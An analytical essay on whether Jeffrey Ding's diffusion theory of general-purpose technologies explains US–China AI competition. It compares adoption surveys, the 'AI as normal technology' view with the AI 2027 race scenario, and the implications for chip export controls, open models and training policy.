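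Ding's theory is about firms reorganising their work around a technology. Most of the AI figures people quote measure something easier, such as how many people use a chatbot or how many firms have tried one. CSIS compiles three comparisons of China and the US, and NBC Connecticut gives more detail on one, a survey by the software company SAS.

| What the figure counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
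| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Respondents who use AI for work (McKinsey, March 2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Organisations using generative AI, trials included (SAS, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations that have fully implemented it (SAS, July 2024) | 19% | 24% |

China's 18-point lead in generative AI use in the SAS survey comes entirely from trials. In China, 64 per cent of organisations were experimenting with the technology, against 41 per cent in the United States. Among organisations that used it at all, 37 per cent in the United States had fully implemented it, compared with 23 per cent in China. Ding would expect this pattern, though the evidence for it is weak.

 

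SAS surveyed 1,600 organisations worldwide, so each national sample was probably a few hundred at most, and a five-point gap could be due to chance. The survey is also more than two years old.

The United States is well ahead of China in AI use per person, according to Microsoft's figures, though CSIS points out that China would still have about 150 million users to America's 58 million. The share matters more than the total for Ding's theory, which concerns how widely a technology spreads within an economy. However, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Fortune (2026) that Chinese users are "basically acting as real-time testers at scale", so a large total could help improve the products that firms later buy.

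Newer surveys of firms don't cover both China and the United States, and their results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used it. The mix of countries and firm sizes probably explains much of the difference. But since two serious surveys can differ this much, comparing a Chinese survey with an American one isn't a reliable way to tell which country is ahead in adopting AI.

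Deep use looks rare in the West. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In China, Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reported on a September survey of 205 executives, which found that AI was moving into production. Almost half of the companies said returns were below expectations, however, and many couldn't calculate them clearly. The two surveys' questions differ too much to rank China against the West, but both results fit Ding's view that the gains from a GPT come late.

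### China's bet on deployment

China's government has adopted a policy close to the one implied by Ding's theory. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in many sectors and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he gave the "AI Plus" programme as an example (Chan 2026). The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who must meet these targets have a reason to count generously, and a firm can install an agent without changing its working practices.

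Some of the evidence for Chinese success concerns the firms that supply AI. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports on a study by RAND, an American think tank. Despite the title, RAND compiled a dataset of companies that develop AI and did not survey companies that adopt it. In each country, only about a fifth of the developers make foundation models, and most of the others build products for particular tasks or industries. American developers concentrate more on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

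China's strength in factories could bring large gains because it manufactures so much. But services produce more than half of its output, and Japan also had excellent factories when it fell behind in computerisation. On Ding's account, AI would also have to change China's banks, hospitals and shops for the country to avoid falling behind as Japan did.

In *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, the economist Diana Choyleva (2026) takes an optimistic view of China's progress, arguing that the country can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. CSIS finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion. The surveys support that caution, but they don't support a confident claim that China is behind in spreading AI either. In a September 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding still held that the United States should worry less about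 China overtaking it and more about the risks of a "peaking power" in a long slowdown. Most of his evidence for that was already several years old. A much better test would be a survey that asked firms in both countries, including service firms, the same questions about changes in their working practices.

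## Does the theory fit advanced AI, or does the first country to build it win?

Surveys of AI use can show which country is ahead only if AI benefits the economy in the way electricity and computers did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades and stay under human control. Supporters of the AI race argument reply that no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself. If AI can, the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI may gain a lasting or decisive advantage, even if its hospitals and small firms adapt slowly.

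### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, such as a new language model, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption. Methods can improve within months. Applications take longer because developers have to learn how a product fails in real use. For example, Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but by then the doctor has noticed the problem and doesn't need a warning.

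Learning from mistakes is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and refining the software, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Adoption adds further delays because firms have to change jobs and routines, and much of what their staff know isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect economic effects to take decades even if AI methods start to improve much faster. They call this their median outcome but don't give it a probability.

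The essay draws only partly on Ding. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay comparing the two camps, describes Narayanan and Kapoor as following his book. They thank him for comments on drafts and cite the book for the claim that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a post in their newsletter, they cite him again to argue that enabling diffusion matters more than building AGI first. But most of their argument about speed comes from other sources, including their own research on prediction tools and Paul David's history of electrification, which Ding also uses. They are also concerned with how quickly and safely any country gains from AI, whereas Ding's theory is about which country does. If AI spread slowly everywhere and no country pulled ahead, they would be right and he would be wrong.

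They also doubt that countries will race to deploy AI carelessly, because a country that puts unsafe AI in its own hospitals or on its roads suffers most of the accidents. They compare AI with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, where the race argument is strongest.

### How a small lead could become a large one

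The best-known version of the race argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises it as a future in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race with espionage and a build-up of weapons. David Feith told a Senate committee that America must win the AI race with China and that export controls are important to keeping its advantages. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) explains why AI might break the historical pattern by contrasting it with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

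For example, suppose two labs are three months apart, and AI of a certain quality makes research ten times as fast. In the three months before its rival also has such AI, the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in 30 months. The rival then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the leader's AI is now ahead by 30 months of research at the old pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that knowledge spreads too quickly for any country to keep a lead. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and they argue in the newsletter post that so many people can't keep secrets. The small gap between the best Chinese and American public models supports their argument. But a lab that kept its best model for its own research would give outsiders much less to copy, and the leading American labs already hold back some of their strongest models.

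A rival that copied the model would still need chips to run thousands of automated researchers. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years.

Even a large lead isn't necessarily decisive. Before the rival caught up, the leader would have to use its lead to do something the rival couldn't undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centres. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Supporters of the race argument could correctly reply that an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better one, but they would still need to explain what the leader would do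 with its advantage.

Technology companies have their own reasons to promote the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the threat from China to argue for policies such as military partnerships and lighter regulation. Their interest in these policies is a good reason to examine the argument for a race carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

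### What AI agents can do in research

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), members of both camps agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI appears. They also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether AI will automate AI research, and what would happen if it did.

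AI agents do best at technical work when success is easy to check. For example, an agent trying to make a program run faster can time each version and keep the fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026) that agents made progress on such tasks in many evaluations over the previous year, and that this led some people to think AI would soon be improving itself.

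Much AI research isn't like that. Researchers often can't tell for some time whether an idea has worked, and they have to pick promising hypotheses, back out of dead ends and consider unusual approaches. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a test of whole research projects in which Narayanan and Kapoor took part. Agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its original authors graded the results. This grading was meant to improve on blind peer review of AI-written papers, in which overstretched reviewers often judge poorly or inconsistently. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the agents couldn't yet do open-ended research, but the test covered only two papers.

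AI can speed up research without doing all of it, but the remaining work limits the speed-up. If coding takes half the time in a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes half as long as before. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time, including much of the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. Agents' progress on tasks that are easy to check makes a substantial speed-up believable, but a tenfold one would require AI to get much better at choosing and running experiments.

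### Does AI remove the shortage of engineers?

Ding's theory depends on engineers being scarce, and in the roundtable Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. Ding's reply doesn't address this challenge, which is serious because AI can do some of the engineering that its own adoption requires, whereas a factory owner who bought a dynamo still had to find someone to redesign the factory.

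A small manufacturer that can rent an AI agent to write its stock-control software has less need to compete for scarce programmers. Countries with few engineers would gain the most. AI could supply the ordinary engineering skill that Ding thinks China lacks, which would undermine his case about China even if he is right that wide adoption decides who leads.

Agents probably won't eliminate the need for skilled people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time at work telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Someone has to know how a hospital ward or a claims department works before an agent can improve it. Countries would then need many people who know their industry well and can judge an agent's work, which is a less technical skill than the one Ding emphasises. He could count this as a new kind of skill infrastructure, but he would need to say so in advance,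 or the theory would fit any outcome. If firms with hardly any technical staff begin to use AI as deeply as firms with many, that will count against his emphasis on engineers.

### How soon will the gains arrive?

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did, partly because most already had a phone or computer to use it on. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI only occasionally. AI use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which implied a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent. Those figures are old, but the 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues also found light use, and most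 firms surveyed reported no effect on productivity.

Investment in AI can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it, though it adds less than it cost if the company imports the chips and other equipment. Ding's theory is about the later productivity gains, when an insurer or a factory produces more per hour because it uses AI.

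Ding would expect small productivity gains so far, since firms have barely begun to reorganise. Small gains are also consistent with the race argument, in which AI automates research inside a few labs before it changes the rest of the economy. In 2026, a researcher couldn't tell from productivity figures alone whether AI was one year from a breakthrough or ten, or whether it would never do much for productivity. It would help more to know whether the labs are making faster progress as AI does more of their research, and whether firms are taking less time to put each new model to serious use.

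There is also little agreement on how long a normal lag would be. In *Engines of Power*, an article on military technology, Ding and Dafoe (2021) count from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they write, its large military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But they mention evidence that the lag has shortened with each GPT. The microprocessor appeared in 1971 and American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, so a lag of that length would put AI's gains in the second half of the 2030s. That could still be consistent with Ding's theory, but a broad productivity boom in 2028 would be harder to reconcile with it.

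### Can military power come first?

Ding treats productivity as the foundation of national power. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), he called economic power "the most fungible and transferable currency". A country that is good at making things can use that ability for many purposes, including war. Ding and Dafoe point out that Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end, and they attribute much of this increase to cheap, plentiful electricity.

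They argue that GPTs change armed forces through many separate improvements, most of which take decades. Electricity's main military uses were communications, searchlights and aiming guns, not the death rays people expected in the late nineteenth century. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains disliked taking orders from shore. Germany didn't equip its whole air force with radio until 1938, 50 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

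Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces need a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored electrical research and trained its own scientists, but Russia had few electrical engineers and bought vital parts abroad. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could read detailed Russian orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt them. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. This suggests that general backwardness doesn't fully explain its failure with electricity, though the evidence is a single comparison between two countries.

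Some of their evidence supports the other side. They cite an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. British codebreakers also exposed the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. Fairly small groups of specialists did this before electricity brought large gains in manufacturing. Britain had a good electrical industry, but it didn't need to lead the world in electrifying its factories. America and China both have strong AI industries, so either might gain a military advantage from AI long before its banks and shops have adapted.

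Cyberattacks are the most likely example. A government could attack with an excellent model, enough chips and a modest number of experts, and the gap that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity suggests that a lead could last long enough to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. But a country is safe only if its hospitals, power companies and small firms install the fixes, which depends on how widely it has spread the relevant skills. A country could therefore lead in cyberattack through invention and still be vulnerable because it is slow at diffusion.

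### What the two views imply for policy

Supporters of the race argument want export controls on advanced chips, because delaying China even briefly could matter enormously if AI research is about to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of any policy that tries to confine powerful AI to a few countries or companies. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs will make limits harder to enforce. They add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that such a policy is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

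Ding's theory doesn't settle whether America should restrict chip sales to China. In the roundtable, he criticises American policymakers for focusing on keeping cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China. But firms need chips to use AI as well as to invent it, and cutting off supplies can slow adoption, as it did in Russia during the First World War, when the country lost access to foreign electrical parts and couldn't make its own. SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, describes a dispute over America's decision to ease limits on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that wide adoption will decide who leads, while the historian Chris Miller sees computing power as one of the few chokepoints America still controls. Huang's premise is close to Ding's, but it isn't obviously a reason to sell, because if adoption decides the contest, chips that help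 Chinese firms adopt AI also help China compete. The best argument for selling is probably a separate one, that Chinese firms would otherwise switch to Chinese chips sooner.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar conflict. Someone who expects a decisive lead will not want to publish the technology behind it. On Ding's theory, publication harms America less, because both countries can use the model and the one that spreads it better gains more. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they encourage competition and give defenders better tools. They concede that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend openness cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

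Ding calls it self-destructive for America to turn away Chinese students, since they widen its pool of AI engineers. His argument is most convincing for students who stay, because those who go home widen China's pool instead. Someone who thinks the first country to build advanced AI wins will worry more about students or staff taking secrets from a leading lab, but tighter security at a few labs would deal with most of that risk without closing universities to Chinese students.

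Ding also supports the technical training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend workforce training, better digital records and open government data. If AI research speeds up soon, a four-year course will finish too late to affect who wins, and AI may already do some of the work it teaches. A course that combined computing with knowledge of a particular industry would probably stay useful longer than one in routine programming.

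Drezner doubts that governments can do much with the theory. If technology takes decades to change the balance of power, the causes of a power transition are in place long before anyone sees the result, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding replies that the training programmes are an example of long-term investment, if the government carries them out fully, and that scholars can at least tell leaders which mistakes to avoid. He adds that his job was to explain how technological revolutions change the ranking of great powers, and that it is up to policymakers to act on the explanation.

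His point about mistakes is good, since a government can change its visa rules this year. But Drezner's objection still has some force, because a politician who pays for engineering courses may wait decades to learn whether they raised productivity. Regular surveys of how firms use AI could show within a few years whether the courses were at least helping AI spread.
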